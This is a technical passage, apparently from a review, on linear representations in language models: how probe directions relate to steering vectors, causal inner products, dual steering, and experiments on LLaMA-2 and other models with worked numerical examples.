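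The estimate also depends on the assumption about the vocabulary. Suppose the tokenizer split "reine" into two tokens, as LLaMA-2's does with "princess", leaving only three words. Knowing that a word is French would then reveal that it is male. The inverse covariance of the three remaining vectors maps (1, 0) to a multiple of (2, −1), and adding that vector raises the log-odds of "roi" against "king" by half as much as those of "queen" against "king". Real vocabularies contain many such incomplete sets. Park and colleagues found that most separable concepts in LLaMA-2 were nearly orthogonal under the estimate, but Lee and colleagues note that later work showed even random concepts can be nearly orthogonal in high-dimensional spaces.

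### Words that belong to no pair

Park and colleagues' definition of pure steering compares words only within counterfactual pairs, so it allows side effects elsewhere. Suppose we add a fifth word, "majesty", which is neither male nor female in this model, and give it the vector (1, −1). If we start at (0, 0) and add 2·(1, −1), the log-odds within the pairs change exactly as before. But the probability of "majesty" rises from 20% to 76%, so the model usually outputs that word instead of one from the pairs.

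In a follow-up from the same group, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, consider all the next-word probabilities together. They describe adding a probe's weights to a context vector as a "type mismatch", because a probe is a function that assigns scores to context vectors, not a step from one context vector to another. Their alternative, dual steering, adds the probe vector to the average unembedding vector

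φ(λ) = Σ P(y | λ) γ(y)

and then finds the context vector that produces the new average. They prove that, of all the context vectors that give the probe a chosen score, the one whose probabilities differ least from the original ones has this form. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as the new one gives less probability to outcomes that were likely before.

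In the original four-word model, the average starts at (1, 0.5), and its second number is the probability of a French word. Moving the average in the direction (1, 0) leaves that probability at one half. If the probe score must be 2, the context vector must be (2, −2), so dual steering matches the pure steering vector. With "majesty" in the vocabulary, no context vector can reach that score without side effects. Dual steering is a compromise that raises the probability of "majesty" to 32% and the log-odds of "roi" against "king" by 1.2.

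A second proof covers cases in which a clean change is possible. It assumes that each paired word's probability is the product of two factors, one for the concept and one for everything else, and that the probabilities of unpaired words depend only on the second factor. Dual steering then disturbs everything else as little as possible. Both proofs assume that we already have a probe that gives the correct probability for every context vector.

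For small changes, dual steering amounts to multiplying the probe by the inverse of a covariance matrix that weights each word by its current probability. At (0, 0), where all words are equally likely, this inverse is Cov(γ)^(−1), the matrix from 2024. Elsewhere it depends on the text, so using Cov(γ)^(−1) everywhere is a simplification if the aim is to keep all the probabilities as stable as possible.

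### Models with the same predictions

If vectors can change without affecting the predictions, a linear pattern in one model might result only from its choice of coordinates. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) investigates which linear properties must hold in every model that assigns the same probabilities to every next word.

Roeder and colleagues had answered part of this in 2021. If two such models have the same number of dimensions, and the context vectors and word differences of at least one of them span its whole space, their vectors are related by an invertible matrix like A above. Differences that are parallel in one model are then parallel in the other. Marconato and colleagues drop both conditions and prove that the vectors must still match, up to an invertible linear map, in the part of the space that affects the dot products. Outside that part, the vectors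 can differ in any way.

For example, suppose we add a third coordinate that is 0 for every context vector, 7 for "queen" and "roi", and 0 for "king" and "reine". The predictions don't change, because the new coordinate adds 0 to every dot product. But queen − king is now (1, 0, 7) and reine − roi is (1, 0, −7). Their cosine is −0.96, so the subspace notion fails for the full vectors.

Marconato and colleagues prove that two word differences are parallel, within the part of the space that affects the model's predictions, if and only if the log-odds for the two word pairs are proportional in every text. With this restriction, the subspace notion describes the model's predictions and not just its coordinates. Proportional log-odds are the counterpart of the equal ratios behind exact word2vec analogies.

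To connect this with probes, they use a property called relational linearity. Take a text s and a question q, such as "Is the text written in English?". The model represents q linearly if the context vector after the text and the question is a fixed linear function of the context vector after the text alone:

λ(s followed by q) = Bλ(s) + c

B is a matrix and c a vector, both the same for all texts. The equation only has to hold in the directions that distinguish the possible answers. The log-odds of "yes" against "no" are the dot product of the left-hand side with γ(yes) − γ(no), so they are a linear function of λ(s). A linear probe on the text alone can therefore predict the answer the model would give to the question, even if that answer is wrong. Marconato and colleagues also derive a version of the subspace notion from relational linearity and, under further conditions, a version of the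 intervention notion. These implications start from relational linearity, so they do not show that a model that satisfies one of the three notions must satisfy the other two.

The result in the title is that relational linearity holds in all models with the same predictions or in none of them, provided that the relevant directions lie in the part of the space that affects the predictions. Relational linearity of this kind therefore cannot be an accident of one model's coordinates. However, the theorem requires a shared vocabulary and identical predictions, and two independently trained models are unlikely to make identical predictions. Even with unlimited training, a model may have too few dimensions to reproduce the statistics of its training text exactly. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that a direction found in LLaMA-2 has a counterpart in Gemma.

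Plots of full word vectors often show parallel differences, although equal predictions guarantee them only in part of the space. To explain this, Marconato and colleagues suggest that the number of dimensions may happen to be small enough for the vectors to span the space, or that the training method or the architecture favours models with parallel differences throughout the space.

### Why training might favour linearity

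*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives an explanation based on training. It treats each possible next word as a list of yes-or-no concepts, some of which the preceding text already determines. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word refers to someone royal, but not whether that person is male or female.

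Their first argument concerns texts that leave the sex open. Suppose the model has learned the correct log-odds of female against male for these texts, and these odds are the same for royal and common people. Then queen − king and woman − man have the same dot product with the context vector of each text. The two differences must therefore be parallel, apart from any component at right angles to all of those context vectors. This is essentially the same explanation as for word2vec, and it applies when the concepts are independent.

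The second argument does not assume independence. When a text determines that the next word is female, the probability of a male word should be 0, which would require infinite log-odds. Training can never reach infinite log-odds, so it keeps lengthening the difference between the two word vectors. Suppose that texts that determine the sex have fixed context vectors, (1, 0) for female and (−1, 0) for male. Every training step then adds a multiple of (1, 0) to each word difference. If queen − king starts at (0, 1) and woman − man starts at (0, −1), they point in opposite directions and their cosine is −1. The cosine rises to 0.8 when both first coordinates have grown to 3, and to 0.98 when they have grown to 10.

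Jiang and colleagues prove that in such a setting the cosine approaches 1. They also prove that if the context vectors are trained too, and all the vectors start at right angles to each other with equal lengths, the difference between the two context vectors ends up parallel to the word differences. The probe direction and the steering direction would then be the same even in ordinary coordinates. This could explain why ordinary cosines are often informative even though the predictions do not determine them.

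These proofs cover a simplified training objective for a single concept, so they establish a tendency but don't show what a full language model will do. Jiang and colleagues tested the idea in simulations with three to seven concepts and random dependencies between them. The average cosine between context differences and word differences was between 0.97 and 0.99, which supports the claim that linearity does not require independent concepts. They found a weaker alignment of the same kind in LLaMA-2.

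### Concepts and layers outside the proof

Park and colleagues' proof requires counterfactual pairs and assumes that a concept's value can be read from the next word alone, as "male" can be read from "king". This excludes many of the concepts researchers most want to steer, such as sycophancy, because no single word shows whether an answer is sycophantic. According to Lee and colleagues, a 2025 extension by Park and colleagues relaxes the need for pairs and covers categories such as "mammal" and "animal", but still requires causal separability.

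The number of concepts is also limited, because at most d directions in d dimensions can all be at right angles to each other, whichever inner product we use. If the four-word model also had to represent capital letters, as in "King", a pure steering vector for sex would need a dot product of 0 with the directions for both language and capitals. Unless those two directions were parallel, only the vector (0, 0) would qualify. LLaMA-2 7B has 4,096 dimensions, so if it represents more than 4,096 mutually causally separable concepts, it cannot have an exact causal inner product. Jiang and colleagues note that models typically represent many more concepts than they have dimensions. In practice, then, the correspondence can at best be approximate.

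The proof applies only to the last layer. This is its most important limitation because probing and steering tend to work best in the middle layers. The proofs of Jiang and colleagues have the same limitation.

The proof relies on adding v changing the log-odds by v·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), whatever the starting point, and this fails in middle layers. After a change at layer 15, the remaining attention and feed-forward blocks transform the vector before it reaches the softmax, in ways that depend on the prompt. One prompt's log-odds might depend on the first coordinate of the hidden state and another's on the second. The two prompts would then have different probe directions for the same pair of words, and no single matrix could turn one probe into the right steering vector for both. Extending the theorem to middle layers would require showing that the later blocks respond to a concept in much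 the same way across prompts.

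## Experiments that start from pairs of words or prompts

The proof applies to word pairs whose differences are exactly parallel, but in real models they are only roughly parallel. Researchers have therefore tested whether roughly parallel differences still give a working probe and a working steering vector. In the last layer they do, although much of this result follows from the softmax formula. In earlier layers, steering works better when the differences between paired prompts point in more similar directions, but these differences are still far from parallel.

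### Left-out pairs

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, including singular to plural, country to capital and English to French. They took most of the word pairs from BATS and used ChatGPT-4 to generate the pairs for eight concepts. They kept a pair only if each word was a single token, which left 63 pairs for singular to plural but only 11 for male to female and 4 for pronoun to possessive ("he" to "his"). A single token can still be ambiguous. For example, "est", French for "east", is also the beginning of "estuary".

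For each concept, Park and colleagues averaged the differences of all the pairs except one and measured how far the left-out difference extended along that average. Leaving the pair out matters when there are few pairs, because each difference contributes to any average that includes it. Even thirteen unrelated differences of equal length, all at right angles to each other, would each have a cosine of 1/√13, or 0.28, with their own average. As a baseline, they measured 100,000 differences between random words along the same direction. The left-out differences extended much further than the random ones for every concept except thing to part ("bus" to "seats").

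However, a difference can extend much further along the concept direction than random differences do and still be far from parallel to it. Park and colleagues made these measurements after whitening, a change of coordinates that makes the unembedding vectors vary equally in every direction. The ordinary dot product in the new coordinates is the estimated causal inner product in the old ones. After whitening, the difference between two random LLaMA-2 tokens has a typical length of √8,192, or about 90, and its extent along any one direction has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. A left-out difference of typical length that extended 14 units along the concept direction would be ten standard deviations from the random average, but its cosine with that direction would be only about 0.15.

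The average result also hardly depends on how we pair the words, because the average French-minus-English difference is always the average French vector minus the average English vector. The "thing to colour" concept passed the test, with pairs such as "ant" and "black", but this may be only because all the second words are colours. The parts of different things have less in common, which may be why "thing to part" failed. A baseline of shuffled pairs from the same concept would show whether the pairing matters, because correct pairing should make the left-out differences less scattered.

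### Reading the language of a Wikipedia page

Park and colleagues then used the French-to-Spanish direction as a probe. They computed it from 35 word pairs alone and took its dot product with the context vectors of 218 passages from French Wikipedia and 214 from Spanish Wikipedia. The word following each passage belonged to a translation pair such as "musique" and "música". As they expected, the French passages tended to score below 0 and the Spanish passages above 0. The male-to-female direction did not separate the languages.

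The passages played no part in computing the direction, so this looks like a strong test of generalisation. But the score has a simple meaning. Apart from a constant factor, it is

λ·(average of γ(Spanish word) − γ(French word)) = average of log [P(Spanish word | x) / P(French word | x)]

where both averages run over the 35 pairs. The softmax formula guarantees this equality even if the 35 differences point in unrelated directions. A model will therefore pass if, in a Spanish article, it usually gives Spanish words higher probabilities than their French translations. The experiment confirms that one can read a concept from LLaMA-2's context vectors without training a classifier, but it is not evidence that the differences are parallel. A better test would be to compare directions from single pairs. If the differences were exactly parallel, any one pair would rank the passages in the same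 order as all 35 together.

### From "king" to "queen"

Park and colleagues steered LLaMA-2 with a vector λ_W, which they calculated by multiplying the male-to-female direction by the inverse covariance matrix. They added this vector, at strengths a of up to 0.4, to the context vectors of 15 prompts that the model would have continued with "king". This raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" but hardly changed those of "King" against "king".

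The rise equals the strength a times λ_W·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), so, as in the proof, it must be the same for every prompt. The 15 prompts therefore give a single measurement, which requires only the unembedding vectors.

The first experiment measured the same quantity. The product λ_W·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) is how far the difference between "king" and "queen" extends along the concept direction after whitening. If the difference for a left-out pair extends 14 units, a steering vector computed from the other pairs will, at a strength of 0.4, raise the log-odds for the left-out pair by 5.6. So in the last layer, parallel differences predict that steering will work, and the evidence for this comes from the left-out pairs.

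Which word becomes the most likely does depend on the prompt, since the other words compete too:

| Prompt | Strength 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long live the | king | Queen | queen | queen | queen |
| The prince matured and eventually became the | king | king | em | queen | queen |
| In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a | king | king | her | woman | woman |

The token "em" is the start of "emperor", and it presumably ranked first because "king" had become less likely. Before any steering, "her" was already the fourth most likely token after "the ruler is usually a". A pronoun makes no sense there, so "her" was probably the start of "hereditary". The vector then made it more likely because the same token is also a female pronoun.

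The steering vector for sex also contained a little of the difference between capital and small letters. After "Long live the", LLaMA-2 ranked "Queen" above "queen" at strengths 0 and 0.1, but below it from 0.2 onwards. A vector that changed only sex would have left the relative odds of these two words unchanged.

### Right angles in high dimensions

After whitening, the directions of most of the 27 concepts were nearly at right angles to each other. In Gemma-2B this was true only after whitening, while in LLaMA-2 the directions were already fairly close to right angles in the original coordinates.

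Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues objected in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) that results of this kind are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". As an extreme example, suppose a vocabulary has only four tokens, with three-dimensional vectors. Unless the four vectors lie in one plane, whitening always turns them into the corners of a regular tetrahedron, whose opposite edges are at right angles. Whitening alone would therefore put "queen" minus "king" at right angles to "banana" minus "seven", and do the same for any other two differences with no word in common.

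Real vocabularies are too large for this to happen exactly. LLaMA-2 has 32,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, and Gemma-2B has 256,000 in 2,048. But in so many dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly at right angles anyway. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.016 for LLaMA-2 and 0.022 for Gemma-2B. When Golechha and colleagues repeated the group's later experiments on categories, they found the same near-right angles for categories of random objects, and even for randomly generated unembedding vectors. The vectors for joy and sadness were also nearly at right angles, although one might expect them to point in opposite directions.

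This objection seriously weakens the claim that right angles between concepts reflect their meanings. It also makes it less impressive that the male-to-female vector leaves most other concepts nearly unchanged, since a random vector of the same length would do the same.

Not all the concepts were at right angles. Park and colleagues found large cosines among their ten verb concepts, and between English-to-French and French-to-German, but not between English-to-French and German-to-Spanish. They attribute this pattern to related meanings, but shared words could account for part of it. For example, the steps from "accept" to "accepts" and from "accept" to "accepted" both start at the same word. If three word vectors have equal lengths and are all at right angles, two differences that share their first word have a cosine of 0.5, whatever the words mean.

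The evidence for a shared direction within a concept still holds despite the objection, because whitening does not make unrelated differences point the same way. If it did, the random pairs and the "thing to part" pairs would also have passed the first test.

### Categories and languages

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) tested the extension of the theory to categories such as "animal", with stricter controls. They took 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and used 70% of the words in each category to compute a vector for that category in Gemma-2B. All words in the category should have the same projection onto this vector, and other words should have a projection of zero.

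On a scale where 1 is the value predicted for members, the remaining 30% of the words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens and repeated the procedure, the remaining words averaged close to 0. Shuffling doesn't change the number of dimensions or the effect of whitening, so neither can explain the original result. This comparison is better evidence of linear structure in the last layer than any of the angles between concepts.

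The theory also predicts that the vector for "animal" is at right angles to the step from "animal" to "mammal". Otherwise, making animal words more likely would also change the share of mammals among them. The measured cosines were close to 0. When Park and colleagues replaced "animal" with a random category, the cosine was far from 0, which they took as evidence against a trivial explanation. Lee and colleagues reply that the difference between the two results is trivial. If the vectors m for "mammal" and r for a random category have equal lengths and are at right angles, then (m − r)·r equals −‖r‖², and the cosine between m − r and r is −0.71.

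A better control computes the two vectors from independently chosen 70% samples of each category's words. The cosine stayed close to 0 for the original unembedding vectors but was around −0.2 for the shuffled ones. This probably adds little to the result for the remaining words. The vector for "mammal" is roughly a weighted average of the mammal words used to compute it, and about 70% of these were also used for "animal". With shuffled vectors, the other 30% score about 0 on the "animal" vector, so the dot product of "mammal" and "animal" is only about 0.7 of the value needed for a right angle, and the cosine is negative. With the original vectors, the other 30% also score about 1, which produces the right angle.

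To test steering, Park and colleagues added vectors of length 1 that contrast two categories and computed the change in log-odds for all pairs of words from those categories. They also computed the change for pairs of words from two narrower categories that the vector should not affect. The table gives the average change and its standard deviation across word pairs.

| Vector added | Change for the same two categories | Narrower categories | Change for the narrower categories |
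|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.1 ± 1.2 | Mammal to reptile | −0.1 ± 1.2 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.8 ± 1.1 | Crystal to food | 0.4 ± 1.5 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.4 ± 0.9 | Athlete to player | −0.2 ± 1.1 |

The averages support the theory, but the theory also requires that the log-odds between each individual pair of narrower words stay the same. A change of 1.2 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 3.3, so many mammal words gained or lost substantially against particular reptile words. The standard deviations in the last column are close to √2, the value for random tokens and any vector of length 1. The steering vectors were therefore much better than random ones at making the intended changes, but no better at keeping the log-odds between individual pairs unchanged.

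*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applied the same kind of analysis to 28 contrasts between languages in three models. The researchers found stable linear directions that were largely separable after the covariance adjustment. The deviations from this pattern reflected how similar the languages are. Near-right angles are again expected by default. The deviations are more informative because chance would not make them follow linguistic similarity, although related languages also share spellings and therefore tokens.

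### Relations in hidden layers

None of these last-layer results depends on how a model computes its context vector. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for vector addition in that computation. They prompted models of 124 million to 176 billion parameters with worked examples of a task, such as naming capital cities, capitalising words or putting verbs into the past tense. For a variety of these tasks, a key part of the mechanism was a simple additive update, usually by a feed-forward block. For instance, it might turn a hidden state that represents Poland into one that represents Warsaw.

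Merullo and colleagues' evidence differs from steering because the model itself adds the vector in an ordinary run. It therefore bears on how models normally use such directions, which an experimenter cannot establish by adding a vector from outside. But they claim only that models "sometimes" work this way, and many relations are less regular than capitalisation.

Subtracting hidden states can also fail to reveal a regular relation because hidden states represent many other properties of a word. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) gives the example of "boat". A model may represent that a boat floats, but also that the word is in lower case, starts with "b" and rhymes with "coat". If the first coordinate of a hidden state represented meaning and the other two represented spelling, two pairs with the same relation might differ by (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3). The cosine of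 these differences is 0.1, but it is 1 if we keep only the first coordinate. The paper proposes that analogies work in hidden states only within a subspace that represents meaning. For surface properties such as a word's first letter, accuracy was much higher with token induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model copy text, than with the raw hidden states.

If this is right, a low cosine between raw differences does not rule out a linear relation. But with few pairs and thousands of dimensions, researchers can always find some subspace in which the differences agree. The subspace therefore has to work for pairs that were not used to choose it.

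Another approach drops the requirement that the step be the same for every pair. In 2023, Hernandez and colleagues tested whether a linear map can turn the hidden state of a subject, such as a country, into that of the related object, such as its capital:

h(object) ≈ W h(subject) + b

Here W is a matrix and b a vector, both fixed for the relation, and the subject's hidden state comes from an earlier layer than the object's. In this sense, the relation from country to capital is linear and the one from company to chief executive is not, although Lee and colleagues report that the models had learned both well. Evidently, a model can know a fact without representing the relation behind it linearly.

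Adding a fixed vector b is the special case of the map Wx + b in which W leaves every vector unchanged. For other choices of W, the differences between output and input are generally not parallel. For example, if W swaps two coordinates and b is 0, the map turns (3, 1) into (1, 3) and (1, 3) into (3, 1). The differences are (−2, 2) and (2, −2), which point in opposite directions, although the map describes both pairs exactly. A successful map is therefore not evidence for the subspace notion, and it does not provide a single steering vector for the relation.

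In 2025, Merullo and colleagues studied GPT-J and OLMo 7B and reported that these linear maps tend to appear when subjects and objects often occur together in the training data, and tend not to when they rarely do. This would explain the contrast between capitals and chief executives, but they leave open whether frequency is the cause. In the deletion experiments on word vectors, analogies survived even without any sentences that contained both words of a pair. The words in frequent pairs may also appear in many other sentences, and that exposure could be what matters. Retraining a language model without the sentences that mention both subject and object would help to separate the two explanations.

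### Agreement between pairs of prompts

The most direct test of whether parallel differences predict control in hidden layers uses the 36 sets of multiple-choice questions from Braun's thesis. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed the mean difference v for each set from 250 pairs at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat. They then added v while the model answered 500 other questions and measured the change in the log-odds of the answer that matched the behaviour. The log-odds moved in the wrong direction on about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

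Adding the difference for one pair to the hidden state of its negative prompt gives exactly the hidden state of its positive prompt. The closer v is to each individual difference, the more closely steering resembles this replacement, so we would expect agreement between the differences to matter. Braun and colleagues measured agreement as the average cosine between the individual differences and v. Across the 36 sets, higher agreement correlated with larger average effects and with fewer questions on which steering backfired. Braun reports in his thesis that both correlations are statistically significant.

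The thesis also gives the lengths of the differences relative to their average, v, which indicate how parallel the differences are. In the sets where steering worked best, the differences were on average about twice as long as v, and in the worst sets they were more than four times as long. The average is shorter because differences in conflicting directions partly cancel. If all the differences have length L, their average cosine with v is ‖v‖/L, so a ratio of 2 corresponds to a cosine of 0.5 and a ratio of 4 to 0.25. The average cosine between two individual differences is roughly the square of this, or about 0.25 in the best sets and at most about 0.06 in the worst.

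Effective steering evidently does not require nearly parallel differences, because averaging many pairs can recover a weak shared direction. Under the same assumption, if r is the ratio L/‖v‖, a vector computed from n pairs has a cosine of about

1/√(1 + (r² − 1)/n)

with the vector one would get from unlimited pairs. For ten pairs, this gives 0.88 when r is 2 and 0.63 when r is 4. With 150 pairs it is still 0.95 when r is 4. This fits Braun's observation that 150 pairs were enough for most sets to reach a cosine above 0.95 with a vector from 500 pairs, and that the more steerable sets needed fewer.

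The method itself probably produces part of the correlation with the size of the effect. Most of the experiments used v at its original length, with a strength of 1. Differences that point in less similar directions produce a shorter v, which has a weaker effect even if its direction is equally good. The correlation with backfiring is better evidence, because shortening a vector does not reverse the effect of a small change.

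Low agreement can occur even when the model represents a behaviour linearly. In the standard version of the experiment, Braun and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the answer itself, for example the letter "A" or "B". Each difference therefore includes the change of letter as well as the change of behaviour. The letter changes can cancel out in the average difference and still lower its cosine similarity with each individual difference.

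High agreement can be just as misleading. Braun also used prompts that began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and recorded the hidden states before the answer. The differences from these prompts agreed so closely that the vector from ten pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from 500, but the resulting vectors steered no better overall. Every positive prompt in a set began with the same instruction, so the differences would have shared a component from its wording whether or not that wording affected the answers. When prompts have the same format, agreement helps to predict which behaviours a vector can steer, but increasing agreement by changing the format did not make steering more reliable. These results come from multiple-choice questions and one model from 2023, so they may not apply to free text or newer models.

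## Why the direction that detects a concept can differ from the one that changes it

Braun and colleagues used mean differences as steering vectors. A probe trained on the same hidden states would usually have a different direction, even if the model represented the behaviour perfectly linearly. In the last layer, a causal inner product connects the two directions. In earlier layers, we can expect them to differ for three reasons. First, probe weights and steering vectors transform differently when the coordinates change, so the angle between them depends partly on the coordinates. Second, the best probe corrects for noise in the hidden states, which helps to detect a concept but not necessarily to change it. Third, a direction that a probe can read may have little effect on later layers.

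### Steps and scores

In the earlier example, doubling the first coordinate of every hidden state turned a step of (1, 1) into (2, 1), but probe weights of (1, 1) into (0.5, 1). For the general rule, replace every hidden state h with Ah + t, where A is an invertible matrix and t a fixed vector. A step v between two hidden states becomes Av, because t cancels. The probe's new weights w′ must give the same scores as before, apart from a constant, so w′·(Ah) must equal w·h for every h. Therefore

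v → Av and w → A^(−T)w

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, published in September 2026, proves that no rule for turning probes into steps works in all coordinates, except the useless rule that turns every probe into 0. Doubling all the hidden states shows why for a rule that multiplies the probe's weights w by a matrix M. Steps double and probe weights halve, so the rule would have to turn w/2 into 2Mw. But M(w/2) is half of Mw, so Mw must be 0. Any useful rule therefore needs an inner product, and it then holds only for changes of coordinates that preserve that inner product, such as rotations. If only the direction of the step matters, the rule also holds under uniform scaling.

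This matters when someone adds a probe's weights to a hidden state, because the effect depends on the coordinates. In the doubling example, the weights are (1, 1) in the old coordinates and (0.5, 1) in the new ones. Adding (0.5, 1) in the new coordinates is the same as adding (0.25, 1) in the old ones, so the same probe gives two different interventions. In general, adding the transformed weights is the same as adding (AᵀA)^(−1)w in the original coordinates. With a suitable A, this can be any vector that has a positive dot product with w. Until we fix the coordinates, "steering with the probe" only means adding some vector that raises the probe's score.

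The mean difference doesn't have this problem, because it is already a step between hidden states. A trained probe has another problem, because the usual penalty on the squared length of w depends on the coordinates. Retraining the probe after a change of coordinates therefore generally gives a different classifier, rather than the old one with transformed weights.

According to the paper, researchers can use the coordinates a model has after training to make claims about that model, but they need evidence that the angles are stable across training runs before generalising from them. The freedom to change coordinates also varies within a model. In ordinary attention, a head compares two sets of vectors to determine which tokens it draws on. One set can undergo any invertible change if the other changes to compensate. This leaves the hidden states between blocks unchanged, so it does not make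 the angles between them meaningless. LLaMA models also divide each hidden state by its root-mean-square size before every block, so ordinary length plays a role in the computation. The angle between a probe and a steering vector therefore needs careful interpretation, but this argument alone does not predict which of them will steer better.

### Why the best probe points away from the mean difference

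Suppose that the hidden states with and without a concept form two Gaussian clouds whose means differ by Δμ and which share a within-class covariance matrix Σ. The logarithm of each density is a quadratic function of h. Because the covariances are equal, the quadratic terms cancel when we subtract one from the other, leaving

log-odds = (Σ^(−1)Δμ)·h + b

The concept therefore satisfies the measurement notion exactly, with weight vector Σ^(−1)Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker note that no other score separates such classes with a higher AUROC.

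For example, suppose the mean difference Δμ is (2, 0), and within each class both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9. Then Σ^(−1)Δμ is proportional to (1, −0.9), which is 42 degrees from Δμ.

| Probe weights | Gap between the classes' average scores | Standard deviation within a class | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Best probe, (1, −0.9) | 2 | 0.44 | 0.9994 |

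The second coordinate does not help predict the label on its own, because its average is the same in both classes. But it tends to be high when noise has raised the first coordinate, so subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first removes most of the noise. The gap between the class averages stays the same, while the spread within each class shrinks by more than half.

Brain researchers met this problem before language model researchers did. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe two recording channels, one picking up a brain signal plus the heartbeat and the other only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first to remove the heartbeat, so its weights, 1 and −1, are equally large even though the second channel contains none of the brain signal.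 In another example, the channel without the signal gets twice the weight of the channel with it. They warn that a surgeon who used classifier weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

In an illustration from Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), true and false statements differ along one direction, but both groups also vary along a second direction that is unrelated to truth and not at right angles to the first. The best probe is at right angles to the second direction, so it cannot point along the truth direction. Similarly, in the numerical example, the hidden states within each class vary most along (1, 1), and the best probe approaches (1, −1) as the covariance approaches 1.

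The noise in this example is uncorrelated with the label, so balancing the data would not make the two directions parallel. In the unbalanced collection of French texts, by contrast, the probe relied on the subject's sex because sex was correlated with the label. The two directions are parallel only if multiplying Δμ by Σ leaves its direction unchanged. Removing the covariance between coordinates is enough in this example but not in general. For instance, if the variances are 1 and 4, the covariance is 0, and Δμ is (1, 1), the best probe is proportional to (1, 0.25), which is not parallel to Δμ.

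A trained probe can differ from the ideal one the formula describes. Researchers often have fewer examples than the hidden state has dimensions. If a plane separates the examples completely and the regularization penalty is very weak, logistic regression tends towards the plane with the widest margin between the two groups. That plane may not be perpendicular to Σ^(−1)Δμ.

### From the probe back to the mean difference

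Multiplying the best probe by Σ undoes the correction for noise. In the example, Σ turns (1, −0.9) into (0.19, 0), which is parallel to Δμ.

Haufe and colleagues prove a more general version. They distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the data, from a pattern, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each coordinate. If the filter is a single probe w, the pattern is proportional to

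Σ_h w

where Σ_h is the covariance of all the hidden states, with both classes pooled. Each entry is the covariance of one coordinate with the probe's score. The pattern is unique if we require that whatever the score leaves unexplained in the hidden states is uncorrelated with the score.

Pooling the classes adds variance only along the mean difference Δμ, so the best probe's pattern is still parallel to Δμ, as Sadeghi and Becker show. In the example, if both classes have the same number of examples, pooling raises the variance of the first coordinate from 1 to 2. Σ_h then maps (1, −0.9) to (1.19, 0) instead of (0.19, 0), which changes the pattern's length but not its direction.

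We can also find the pattern without training a probe. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) fits a separate linear regression for each coordinate of a network's internal vectors, with the concept label as the predictor. The slopes form the pattern, which is the difference between the two class averages when the label has only two values.

This makes the mean difference a good description of how hidden states differ between examples with and without the concept, but it doesn't describe how the model uses those states. It therefore may not predict what happens when we change them, just as a pattern can show where a brain signal appears without predicting the effect of stimulating those places.

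### Directions that later layers barely use

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, call the gap a "predict/control discrepancy". They suggest that it could arise because a model holds several copies of the same concept. Imagine a layer that adds information about the previous token to each hidden state:

new h(i) = h(i) + B h(i − 1)

Here B is a rotation that keeps information from the current token separate from information from the previous token. If v is the direction for toxic content before this layer, then after it, toxicity in the current token still appears along v, and toxicity in the previous token appears along Bv.

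Now suppose we train a probe on the last token of each prompt, which is always a harmless function word. Only the previous token can be toxic, so the probe learns Bv. But the toxicity of the next word may depend more on the current token. Suppose the log-odds of a toxic next word are 3 times the amount of v plus the amount of Bv. Then one unit of the probe direction raises them by 1, while a step of the same length that mixes v and Bv in the proportion 3 to 1 raises them by √10, or about 3.2. Wattenberg and Viégas present their example as hypothetical. It is plausible because attention copies information between tokens, but it does not show how often real probes fail this way.

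Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured how the later layers respond. They studied 50 concepts in four models from 2023 and 2024, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They define a concept's expression as the total probability of the next words associated with it, so refusal might include "cannot" and "won't". Let r be 1 for those words and 0 for all others, and let J be the Jacobian, which converts a small step v in the hidden state into changes in the logits. For a small step,

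change in the concept's probability ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

The standard deviations σ and the correlation are computed over the vocabulary, with each word weighted by its current probability. The paper calls the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity is how much the step changes the logits relative to each other. Responsiveness is highest when the concept's words have a total probability of one half. Alignment is high when the step mainly raises the logits of the concept's words.

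Suppose "cannot" is the only refusal word and has a probability of 20%, and a step raises its logit by 1 per unit of length without changing the other logits. Capacity and responsiveness are both √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, and alignment is 1, so the probability of refusal rises at a rate of 0.16 per unit. If "cannot" starts at 0.1%, the same step raises its probability at a rate of only 0.001 per unit. The log-odds rise by 1 per unit in both cases, so the difference comes from measuring the effect in probabilities. Because responsiveness does not depend on v, it can explain why steering works better on some prompts than on others, but only capacity and alignment can explain why one direction steers better than another on the same prompt.

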